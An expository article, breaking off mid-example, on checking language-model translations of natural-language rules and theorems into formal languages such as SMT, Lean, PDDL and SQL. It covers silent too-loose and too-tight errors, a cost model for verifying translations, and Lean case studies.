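# Checking machine-generated formal translations before use: when a translation is easier to verify than an answer

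## What a formal translation is and where it can go wrong

A formal translation is a statement, set of rules or query that a language model has translated from ordinary language, called the source text, into a formal language. A formal language has a fixed grammar and gives every well-formed expression one exact meaning, so a program called a solver can work out what follows from an expression. Combining a language model with a solver is useful because the model can handle almost any wording but makes mistakes in long chains of reasoning, which a solver almost never does. The solver cannot process English, so it needs the model's translation.

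Mathematicians call the task autoformalization. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and found people in logic, planning and knowledge representation doing the same thing, mostly without using that word. To cover all these fields, they propose defining formalization as turning an informal expression into a valid expression of a formal reasoning language that is equivalent in meaning under some criterion. Autoformalization is formalization done by a computer. Choosing the criterion is delicate because formal languages usually express less than English does, so some meaning is lost and somebody has to decide which parts matter for the job. A translation is faithful if it means what the source text's author intended.

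### One rule, from sentence to answer

Suppose a shop posts the rule "orders over 100 dollars ship free" on its website, and a customer with a 120-dollar order asks whether the shop can charge for delivery. The rule and the question together are the source text.

A model now translates them. Suppose the target is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The translation might look like this:

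```
(declare-const total Real)
(declare-const fee Real)
(assert (=> (> total 100) (= fee 0)))
(assert (= total 120))
(assert (> fee 0))
(check-sat)
```

The first two lines introduce two numbers, the order total and the delivery fee. The third line is the rule that if the total is greater than 100, the fee equals 0. The next two lines describe the customer's worry, a total of 120 with a fee above zero, and the last line starts the solver. No pair of numbers meets all the conditions, so the solver returns `unsat`, for unsatisfiable.

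A person, or often the same model, then restates this result in ordinary language, such as "No, the shop cannot charge you for delivery." That takes some care, because the solver was checking whether the rule could be broken, so the reassuring result is that it finds no way to break it.

With 80 in place of 120, the solver returns `sat` and suitable values, such as a total of 80 and a fee of 5. These values are a witness, which is something that lets anyone check the answer directly, in this case by putting the two numbers into the rule. A bare `unsat` has no witness, so it can't be checked this way.

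Real systems add steps to this chain. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (Ramírez and Alvarez, 2026) puts a checking layer between the model and the solver. This layer looks for the source of each extracted fact in the problem text and rejects any translation that mentions an unknown object. *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) adds steps because proof checkers accept statements, not questions. Given "find all positive roots of x² − 4 = 0", its system first has a model solve the problem in English, then translates the problem and the proposed answer together into a claim that can be true or false. A separate translation turns the English solution into a proof outline, and an automated prover tries to fill in the small steps. Only answers that pass are counted in the vote on the final result.

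### The main target languages

The target language determines what kinds of questions the solver can handle. The shipping rule, or something close to it, can be expressed in all of the common target languages.

| Target | What it expresses | The shipping rule as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean statement | A claim that someone must then prove | For every order that the checkout program processes, a total above 100 gives a fee of 0 |
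| SMT constraints | Conditions that must hold together | If total > 100, then fee = 0 |
| Temporal logic | What holds at all times, or at some later time | At all times: after a customer places an order over 100 dollars, the shop eventually sends it without a fee |
| Planning model | Actions, with the conditions they need and the effects they have | The action "ship free" needs an order over 100 dollars; afterwards the parcel is on its way and the customer owes no fee |
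| Optimisation model | A quantity to make as small or as large as possible, within limits | Split a shopping list into orders so that the fees add up to as little as possible |
| Database query | Which records to fetch | All past orders with a total above 100 and a fee above 0 |

Even a short sentence can require the model to add information that the sentence leaves out. One planning example in the survey by Mensfelt and colleagues describes an action that flies an airplane from one airport to another, after which the airplane is in the new location. The formal version must also include the condition that the airplane is at the first airport before the flight and the effect that it is no longer there afterwards. A human reader supplies both without noticing, but a planner that lacked the second could treat the airplane as being at both airports after the flight.

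### Statement, proof and kernel

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. Its community-reviewed library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Mathematicians use "theorem" to mean either a claim or a claim together with its proof. Lean separates the statement, which is the claim, from the proof, which either establishes the statement or fails to.

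Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, includes a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles because it is well formed. Somebody would discover the mistake only when trying to prove the statement.

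An error that makes the formal statement weaker than intended is harder to catch, because a weaker statement is easier to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 rather than the paper's main theorem.

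A proof assistant's kernel decides whether a proof is valid. People and models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are small programs that construct the steps. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic must produce a proof term that the kernel then checks, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and everything it imports. An author can therefore still leave a statement unproved, deliberately or by oversight, by declaring an extra axiom or marking a gap with the placeholder `sorry`. A one-line command reveals both by listing the axioms a theorem depends on.

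Kernels can have bugs too, and one came to light in Lean's kernel in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing an odd number N by 3N + 1, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, and that it also got past an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

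People disagree about how much a second checker helps. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post written that same week, notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, but its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura's postmortem, two days later, reported some such cases. A search with an OpenAI security model had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. That proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the compiler could still have bugs, but the room for error at this step is now small.

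Lean can confirm that a formal statement has a proof, but as *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference points out, it cannot check whether the statement is the one its author intended. Checking the proof with more kernels doesn't help with this. Even after the manual's strictest procedure, users must still trust, according to the manual, that the statement contains no human error.

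The formal proof, unlike the statement, does not always have to match the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In one, the statement is already correct in Lean and the model has to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the model has to translate a whole text, including its arguments. Success at the first task, which is easier, does not show that the written proof was right, because the model may have changed the argument. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This is a serious objection if the aim is to vet a paper, but a changed argument is acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement is faithful.

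### Where an error can enter

The source text can be ambiguous or wrong. "Over 100 dollars" doesn't specify whether the shop counts the total before or after a discount code, or whether the total includes tax. The manager may also have meant "100 dollars or more" and written the sentence carelessly. In that case, a word-for-word translation is unfaithful to what the manager meant, even though the model made no mistake.

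Even a small mistake in the translation itself can change the rule's meaning. Suppose the model writes "at least 100" where the rule has "over 100". The translation is then too tight, meaning that it forbids something the source text allows, here a fee on an order of exactly 100 dollars. If the model instead swaps the two halves of the rule, the translation becomes "if the fee is 0, the total is greater than 100". This version is too loose, meaning that it allows something the source text forbids, here a fee on the 120-dollar order. It is also too tight, because it forbids free delivery on an 80-dollar order, which the source text allows. The solver still returns a result for these translations and gives no error message, so such mistakes are called silent errors. Zhou and colleagues describe one in their root-finding problem, where dropping the word "positive" makes the wrong answer x =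 ±2 correct under the translation, and the prover verifies it.

Contradictions are worse, because a solver can derive anything from contradictory premises. A translation is vacuous if it is true only because its premises contradict each other or its conditions can never be met. Suppose the model adds a stray line limiting every total to 50 dollars. For the 120-dollar basket, the solver then returns `unsat` whatever the fee rule is, and in the set-up above `unsat` means the claim holds. The customer hears, correctly, that delivery is free, but the solver would also have returned `unsat` if it had been checking whether free delivery was possible, which would have meant that it was not.

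Solvers and kernels also have bugs, as the Collatz episode showed. But many people use the same solver, and fixing a bug helps all of them, whereas each translation is new and nobody may have read it.

Errors can also occur at the last step, when the solver's result is put back into ordinary language. For the 80-dollar order the solver returned `sat`, which means that a fee is possible. The reply "you will have to pay for delivery" overstates this result, because the rule places no constraint on the fee for smaller orders. Even a fee of minus 5 dollars would satisfy it, since the formal translation doesn't require fees to be non-negative.

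The solver guarantees only that the formal result follows from the formulas. Its input did not include the sentence on the website, so the result is guaranteed to be right only if the formulas are. Ramírez and Alvarez warn that when the translation is wrong, a solver may "make the answer look more rigorous without making it more correct".

The guarantee apparently can't be extended back to the source text. Mensfelt and colleagues consider a fully formal check of equivalence impossible even in principle, because the intended meaning of ordinary language is informal and a prover can't work with it. In practice, people use a validation criterion, which is a computable approximation of faithfulness. One option is back-translation, which turns the formal version into ordinary language again and compares it with the source text. Another is an equivalence check, which uses a proof or a solver run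 to show that two translations imply each other. A third is a judge model, a language model that gives an opinion on whether the translation is faithful. Where the right answer is already known, people can check whether the solver reaches it, but a wrong translation can also pass this test, as the 50-dollar slip would.

### From competition problems to proofs nobody reads

The word autoformalization dates from 2018, when researchers were still training special systems for it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) that general models could do it when given a few examples. They had Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, translate 150 school competition problems for the proof assistant Isabelle, and judged 38 of the translations perfect. Codex also correctly translated an Olympiad problem stating that no function f satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987.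 It failed on an easier problem about a linear function, where it wrote `linear f` as though Isabelle already had a suitable definition under that name.

From 2023 on, researchers built pipelines in which the model only translates and a solver does the reasoning, for tasks such as logic puzzles and planning. Some gains were large. Zhou and colleagues beat plain majority voting by more than 12% on a standard set of school word problems. With a model small enough for a home computer, Ramírez and Alvarez solved 98% of 120 ordering puzzles, against 70% for a majority vote over five of the same model's own answers. On some other kinds of puzzle, they found that asking the model directly worked better.

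Meanwhile, formal proofs grew longer. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a machine formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales reports ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. Nobody is going to read either of these two proofs. But *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.

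## When checking the translation costs less than checking the answer

Lean has checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, so a mathematician who wants to rely on the result only has to read the statement. People who combine language models with solvers often expect to save work the same way, by checking the translation carefully and leaving the rest to a program. How much work they save depends on how long the translation is, how many questions it will answer and how hard the answers are to check directly.

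### The argument

The argument has four premises. The translation is short compared with the reasoning that follows from it. A reader can trace each part of the translation to a phrase in the source text. A trusted program does the searching. One translation can serve many questions, so people need to check it only once.

Take a workshop that earns 20 dollars on each chair and 50 on each table. A chair takes 3 hours to make, a table takes 6, and the workshop has 60 hours. It must make at least twice as many chairs as tables, and the owner wants to earn as much as possible. With c for the number of chairs and t for the number of tables, the translation has three lines:

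| Source text | Formal translation |
|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible, at 20 dollars a chair and 50 a table | Maximise 20c + 50t |
| A chair takes 3 hours and a table 6, with 60 hours in all | 3c + 6t ≤ 60 |
| At least twice as many chairs as tables | c ≥ 2t |

An optimiser returns 10 chairs and 5 tables, which earn 450 dollars. It is easy to confirm that this plan takes 60 hours and has twice as many chairs as tables, but harder to confirm that no other plan earns more. The rules allow 66 combinations of whole numbers, few enough to check by hand. A factory with 50 products has far too many combinations to check, though its translation might still fit on a page or two. If the workshop has 80 hours next month, the owner changes one number and runs the optimiser again.

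In mathematics the difference in length can be much greater. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI had put the statements and proofs in separate files. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1.

The checker traces each phrase to a formula to find anything the model left out, then traces each formula back to a phrase to find anything it added. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research in economics and computation, has a dashboard that shows each statement from a paper next to its Lean version. A person records whether the two match, without checking the proof. The library's developers have found the most errors at this step. One error that is easy to miss when reading quickly is assuming, in the Lean statement,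 something that was supposed to be proved.

*M2F* (2026), a system that translates whole textbooks and papers into Lean, relies even more heavily on human readers. An expert compares every statement the system will try to prove with its source passage, and only this comparison counts as evidence of faithfulness. Models may help sort the statements, but a model wrote them, and a reviewing model could make the same mistakes. The experts found nothing to change in the textbook translations. This suggests the translations are faithful, but the early runs have no log of individual statements from which an outsider could judge how thorough the experts were.

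Leaving the search to a program moves the risk of error to the translation. *FOL-Proof* (2026) makes this point about English sentences translated into logic. The shift helps only if errors are easier to find in the translation than in the answer. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes the same shift in a long project on a quantum complexity result. As models get better at finding proofs, keeping the statements faithful becomes one of the main difficulties.

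The timing of the check also matters. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system in which several AI agents formalize research mathematics, has one agent compare the target theorem with the source before the others start proving anything. If the target is wrong, the computation spent proving lemmas for it is wasted. The checking agent may report a mismatch but not edit the statement.

The premise about reuse fits written rules particularly well. *PolicyGuard* (2026) turns an organisation's policy into formal rules once and applies them to many documents, so people can inspect and test the rules separately from any document. But a language model still has to extract the facts that the rules refer to from each new document, and checking the rules does not verify those facts.

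### Correcting a planning model once

Some of the best evidence comes from planning. In earlier systems, a language model wrote each plan and a person corrected it, often pointing out the same mistake repeatedly in slightly different situations. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, instead had the model write a description of the domain in the planning language PDDL, listing what each action requires and what it changes. People correct this description, and an ordinary planner then uses it to make all the plans. Users who don't know PDDL can read and correct the description in English.

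They argue that correcting an action is no harder than correcting a plan. Anyone checking a plan must keep the requirements and effects of every action in mind anyway, and once an action is right, nobody has to correct it again. This is plausible, but they counted corrections and did not measure how long people took to make them.

In one experiment, GPT-4 described 41 actions in three domains, 22 of them for a household robot with one arm. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors. Three were syntax errors, which a validator can catch, and 56 were factual. For example, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object even if something else was stacked on top of it. Correcting the factual errors took 59 messages, because GPT-4 needed one reminder and twice introduced a new error.

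They then tried 48 tasks in two of the domains:

| How the system made its plans | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with a program checking its plans against the corrected description | 48% | 33% |
| An ordinary planner using the corrected description | 95% | 100% |

The corrected description made a large difference, especially when a planner did the searching. All of the planner's failures came from errors in translating the goals. Each task had its own goal, which GPT-4 translated from the user's request, so here too part of the translation was new every time.

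The experts had sent 59 messages by the time the planner attempted 48 tasks, more than one per task. Most of the saving would therefore come from future tasks, which would need no further corrections to the actions. The result also depended on which model wrote the descriptions. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors in its own, so checking them would have taken far longer. It was also worse at using feedback. When the researchers asked it to correct GPT-4's errors, it did not fix all of them and sometimes added new ones.

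A position paper from the same group, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), turns this into a general design. Experts help the model write the domain description "once per domain", and they approve it. Users help complete the specification "once per problem". Nobody intervenes while the system searches for a plan, because for complex problems that would take more time than people have.

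### When the check pays for itself

A simple cost model shows how the premises fit together. Let T be the time it takes to check the translation once, A the time it takes to check one answer directly, and S the time it takes to run one query on a translation that somebody has already checked. For n questions, checking every answer takes nA. Checking the translation and then running the queries takes T + nS. If A is greater than S, the second way is faster when

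n > T / (A − S)

If T is 120 minutes, A is 16 and S is 1, then T / (A − S) is 120 / 15, or 8. With eight questions, both methods take 128 minutes. With nine, checking the translation takes 129 minutes in all, and checking the answers takes 144. With a hundred, the totals are 220 and 1,600 minutes. If A is no greater than S, checking the translation never saves time, however many questions there are.

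Changing one of the times can move this point a long way. All the figures below are made up for illustration:

| Situation | T | A | S | Pays from question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| Each question brings a new goal or new facts that take 5 minutes to check | 120 | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| The answers are easy to check | 120 | 3 | 1 | 61 |
| The translation takes a working week to check | 2,400 | 16 | 1 | 161 |
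| The answer is a proof that would take 1,000 hours to read | 120 | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |

The systems for planning and for company policies are like the second row. A theorem is like the last row, because it is a single question and the only work saved is reading the proof. Most logic puzzles are also single questions, but they have no long proof to read. Each puzzle needs its own translation, and a person can often test a proposed solution against the clues about as quickly as they could read the formulas.

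The model also assumes that the translation stays the same. If the rules change every week, somebody has to check at least the changed parts every week, and n is only the number of questions asked between checks.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that the two checks are equally reliable. Someone who misses a mistake in one answer may still catch the next, but a mistake missed in the translation can affect every later answer. This is a reason to spend more time checking the translation than seems necessary at first, and the extra time is fairly modest. With the original figures, doubling the time to 240 minutes means that checking the translation saves time from the 17th question instead of the ninth.

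### What the answer shows when the translation is wrong

Sometimes a wrong translation produces an answer that is visibly wrong. Suppose the model reverses the workshop's rule about chairs and tables and writes 2c ≥ t instead of c ≥ 2t. The optimiser returns 4 chairs and 8 tables, for 480 dollars. The owner wanted at least twice as many chairs as tables, so anyone who compares the plan with the original rule will notice the mistake.

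Now suppose the model gets all three lines right but adds a stray limit, c ≤ 8. The optimiser returns 8 chairs and 4 tables, for 360 dollars, which is 90 dollars less than the best plan would bring in. Checking the answer against the source text would not reveal the error, because the plan has twice as many chairs as tables, takes 48 hours and obeys every rule.

A suspicious owner might ask about the 12 unused hours, which are enough for two more chairs and one more table. Here, that leads to the best plan. But a plan for a large problem nearly always leaves some hours or materials unused, and the owner can only find out whether a better plan exists by solving the problem again.

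The difference depends on whether the error makes the rules too loose or too tight. The reversed rule is too loose. It allows every plan that the real rule allows, and many others, so the optimiser searches all the permitted plans and some forbidden ones. If the best plan it finds is permitted, it must be the best permitted plan, and the error has done no harm. If the plan is forbidden, checking it against the source text will show this. The stray limit is too tight, so the optimiser searches only some of the permitted plans. Whatever it finds will pass the check, even if the limit excluded a better plan.

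The same reasoning applies to solvers that only look for some plan, or report that none exists. If the rest of the translation is right, the possibilities are:

| Solver's result | If the translation is too loose | If the translation is too tight |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is a plan" | The plan may break a source rule, and a reader can see this | The plan obeys the source rules |
| "This plan is optimal" | If the plan obeys the source rules, it really is optimal | There may be a better plan, and nothing in this one shows it |
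| "No plan is possible" | No plan is possible under the source rules either | A plan may exist, and there is nothing to inspect |

Guan and colleagues' robot illustrates the first row. If the description given to the planner leaves out stacked objects, the planner may produce a plan in which the robot pulls a plate out from under a pile of others. A person reading the plan could notice the mistake. If the description instead included a requirement that doesn't really exist, the planner might report that the robot can't do the task, and the user would have no plan to check.

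Some optimisers can also give a reason why a plan is optimal. For the correct translation, the reason could be this equation:

20c + 50t = 7.5(3c + 6t) + 2.5(2t − c)

The first bracket is at most 60 because of the hours, and the second is at most 0 because of the rule about chairs and tables, so no plan can earn more than 450 dollars. With the stray limit, the corresponding equation is

20c + 50t = 45c + 25(2t − c)

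Here the second bracket is again at most 0, and 45c is at most 360 only because c is at most 8. The owner can now ask where the 8 came from, which exposes the error only because it means comparing part of the translation with the source text. A witness can reveal errors that make the translation too loose, but not the too-tight errors behind an "optimal" or "impossible" result. For these results, someone has to check the translation, or the part the result depends on, even when that takes longer than looking at the answer.

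### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files, without a paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary prose had run past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. Reading the Lean version at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

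Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints all the statements and counts 19 lines, or 24 with the list of axioms. Of the five theorems they cover, one is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, one makes the same claim in the release's own words, and three extend it to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with the endorsement of the organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib. They went through four questions that Xena had published eight days before the proof came out:

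- Is the statement right? It was the vetted one from Mathlib.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

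Only the first question required someone to understand the mathematics, and most of that work was already done. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, so people had to read those from scratch.

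Checking took little machine time for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the checker nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernels run on a single thread and take much longer, but they can run unattended.

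Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that its statements were identical to the originals and that all six kernels he ran accepted it. So people who had read the statements in the first release could largely reuse that work for the second.

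They could not reuse it completely because the two releases use different versions of Mathlib, and the same twenty lines could mean something different if a definition they depend on had changed. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland, who compared the two versions and found that the top-level definitions matched but some lower ones differed: "we have not checked formally that the two versions are equivalent." There is no sign of a difference in meaning, but a checked translation is only safe to reuse while everything it refers to stays the same.

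The twenty lines are also short because they build on a lot of earlier work. When Sutherland ran con-leche on the file that holds the five statements and the material exported with them from Mathlib, it went through 51,692 declarations, including definitions that someone had to write and check. Mathlib has had more than 700 contributors, by Hales' count, and their work over nine years is why T was so small in November 2026.

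### Answers that carry their own witness

If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, whether or not a model translated the problem faithfully. The same is true of timetables, routes and seating plans, as long as the question is only whether one exists. Checking the translation offers little here, because checking the answer takes very little work and may be quicker than running a query and restating its result.

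Checking the translation becomes useful again when a witness alone can't answer the question. A timetable with no clashes shows that such a timetable exists, but not that it is the shortest one possible, so the school again has to trust the claim that it is optimal.

Even a mathematical argument can be easier to check directly, if it is short enough for people to follow. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi report that on the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument that they had verified themselves. Nobody needed a formal statement to settle whether it was right.

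### Statements that rest on new definitions

The August 2026 results went less smoothly, even though each had a Lean proof and a short statement. One of them is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about recovering certain groups from algebras built out of them. Its statement is 223 lines, which Kallel and El Louadi consider an afternoon's reading for the right person. Four weeks after publication, people were still arguing about whether the counterexample was real.

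Kallel and El Louadi attribute the problem to the definitions. The twelve statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 new definitions, even though every file imports Mathlib. The Connes statement alone has 22 of the new definitions. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term, which for the Connes statement takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who is also fluent in Lean, and very few people are both. The project's records list the files as reviewed by an AI agent.

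The critics claimed that the groups in the counterexample lack a property the conjecture requires. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If the definitions are right, Lean's kernel has already checked that the groups have the property, and the critics are mistaken. A specialist could therefore have largely settled the question by reading the 22 definitions, but as far as the public record shows, none had done so.

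They also point out that T and A may measure different people's time, which the formula for n leaves out. If the specialists in a field can spend H hours a week reading formal statements, and each statement takes them a hours, the field can check at most H/a statements a week, however fast the models produce proofs. With 40 hours a week and 16 hours per statement, it can check five statements every two weeks. Kallel and El Louadi expect this limit to hold because, in their view, nothing brings a close to zero. But their evidence comes from two releases by one company, and the Riemann hypothesis shows that a can become very small when the definitions are already in a trusted library. They also recommend using library definitions wherever possible.

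For some statements, those definitions don't exist yet. The Hodge conjecture is an open problem in geometry, and just stating it in Lean is a large project. Xena describes a proposed formal statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which still lacks some of the necessary concepts. If someone proved that statement, the meaning of the theorem would depend on all of those lines.

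The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, has a formal proof. The original argument fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents produced a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which around 5,600 are crucial because they contain the definitions.

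That is about one crucial line for every 7,700 lines of proof, a far better ratio than the 379 to 1 that Kallel and El Louadi measured by file size. But 5,600 lines of specialised definitions are a lot to read, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that fit into none of the infinite families. A longer proof improves the ratio but doesn't reduce T, which depends on how much there is to read and how hard it is. Still, reading the definitions is far less work than reading the proof, and once people have checked them, they can reuse them for other theorems about the same groups.

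According to Xena, the proof itself is for now the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense. If a mistake in a definition had replaced one of the 26 groups with something else, the real group would be missing from the list. The statement that the list is complete would then be false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. The proof is weaker evidence that the list contains no extra groups. If a faulty definition let some in, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and a proof could go through without anyone noticing the mistake.

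## Wrong translations that run without an error

Silent errors, such as a faulty definition of a group, occur in every target language. Most are of a few familiar kinds, so someone who knows those kinds can look for them.

Rules, theorems and queries can all be too loose or too tight, but the two are easy to confuse in theorems. A theorem rules out counterexamples. An extra hypothesis makes the theorem apply to fewer cases, so it rules out fewer of them and is too loose. A missing hypothesis makes it too tight.

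| Translation | Too loose | Too tight |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for a solver | A missing rule | An invented rule |
| Theorem | An extra hypothesis or a weaker conclusion | A missing hypothesis or a stronger conclusion |
| Database query | Extra rows in the result | Missing rows in the result |

A translated theorem that claims more than intended is often false, so a failed proof or a counterexample may expose the error. If the theorem claims less than intended, there is usually no sign that the translation is wrong.

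Many of the examples below come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. Some of the code leaves out details such as number types.

### Edge cases and arithmetic

Xena's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem needs two more conditions to deal with zero:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n                     -- wrong
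∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n     -- right
```

The first line is too tight, because it forbids a = b = c = 0, which the real theorem allows.

Zero can also spoil a definition. In group theory, a growth function counts the elements that one can write as a product of at most n generators. A group has polynomial growth if some C·nᵈ bounds this count. *Formal Conjectures* gives this correction:

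```
∀ n : ℕ, GrowthFunction S n ≤ C * n^d     -- wrong
∀ n > 0, GrowthFunction S n ≤ C * n^d     -- right
```

At n = 0 the count is 1, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0, so the bound can hold only if d = 0. The bound is then a constant, which only finite groups satisfy, so the definition is too tight. But a theorem beginning "every group of polynomial growth" would become too loose, because it would cover only finite groups. A reader therefore has to check where a definition appears to tell whether the error makes the statement too tight or too loose.

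In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. They found that the Lean version of Erdős problem 507, which concerns the smallest triangle among a set of points, wrongly let a triangle use the same point twice and gave some triangles a negative area.

Lean also gives a result for calculations that have none in ordinary arithmetic. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 and 7 / 2 is 3, and dividing by zero gives 0. Suppose a hospital must have at least one nurse for every four patients:

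```
patients / nurses ≤ 4     -- wrong
patients ≤ 4 * nurses     -- right
```

The first line accepts two kinds of ward that it should reject. A ward with 19 patients and 4 nurses passes because integer division rounds 19 / 4 down to 4, and a ward with 20 patients and no nurses passes because 20 / 0 is defined as 0. Neither case produces a warning. A similar error can occur with SMT solvers, which can assign any value to a division by zero.

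The type of number matters too. *Formal Conjectures* points out that someone filling in the blank in "1 / 2 * 2 = ?" could correctly enter 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, or 1 if they are fractions.

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs of mathematical statements and formal translations, and sorted the errors into 28 categories. They describe rounding errors like these, and errors in the order of operations, as easy to overlook because the code compiles and looks right.

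### Quantifiers and brackets

The order of "every" and "some" can change a rule completely. Take "every shift must have a first-aider on duty":

```
∃ p, ∀ s, FirstAider p ∧ OnDuty p s     -- wrong
∀ s, ∃ p, FirstAider p ∧ OnDuty p s     -- right
```

The first line is too strict because it requires the same first-aider to work every shift. If the other rules limit working hours, the solver will report that no rota is possible. The opposite swap would make a translation too loose.

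Moalla and colleagues found this mistake in problem 16 from Ben Green's list of open problems. The Lean version used a single number as the answer for every N, but the correct value depends on N. Erdős problem 944 in *Formal Conjectures* had a less visible version of the same error. The problem is whether, for every k and r in a certain range, some graph has a particular property. The graph's set of vertices was fixed earlier in the file, so it could no longer be chosen in the Lean statement.

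A misplaced bracket can have an equally large effect. Erdős problem 1054 includes the question whether f(n)/n is unbounded, for a certain function f. In Lean, `⊤` stands for infinity:

```
limsup (fun n => f n / n = ⊤)     -- wrong
limsup (fun n => f n / n) = ⊤     -- right
```

The first line means that f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n. This never happens, because each f(n) is finite. The translation is too strict, so the answer to the formal question is "no" regardless of the answer to the original one.

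Database queries have the same problem because SQL, the standard query language, applies AND before OR. *ErrorLLM* (2026), which classifies errors in SQL queries, has an example about finding Grade 3 students with a score above 90 in maths or English:

```
WHERE grade = 3 AND math > 90 OR english > 90       -- wrong
WHERE grade = 3 AND (math > 90 OR english > 90)     -- right
```

The first query is too loose because it also returns students from all the other grades who did well in English. These extra students are easy to miss in a long list of names.

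### Hypotheses and conclusions

Suppose a shop's rule is "members' orders over 100 dollars ship free". A model can drop a condition or add one:

```
(=> (> total 100) (= fee 0))                          ; too tight
(=> (and member (> total 100)) (= fee 0))             ; right
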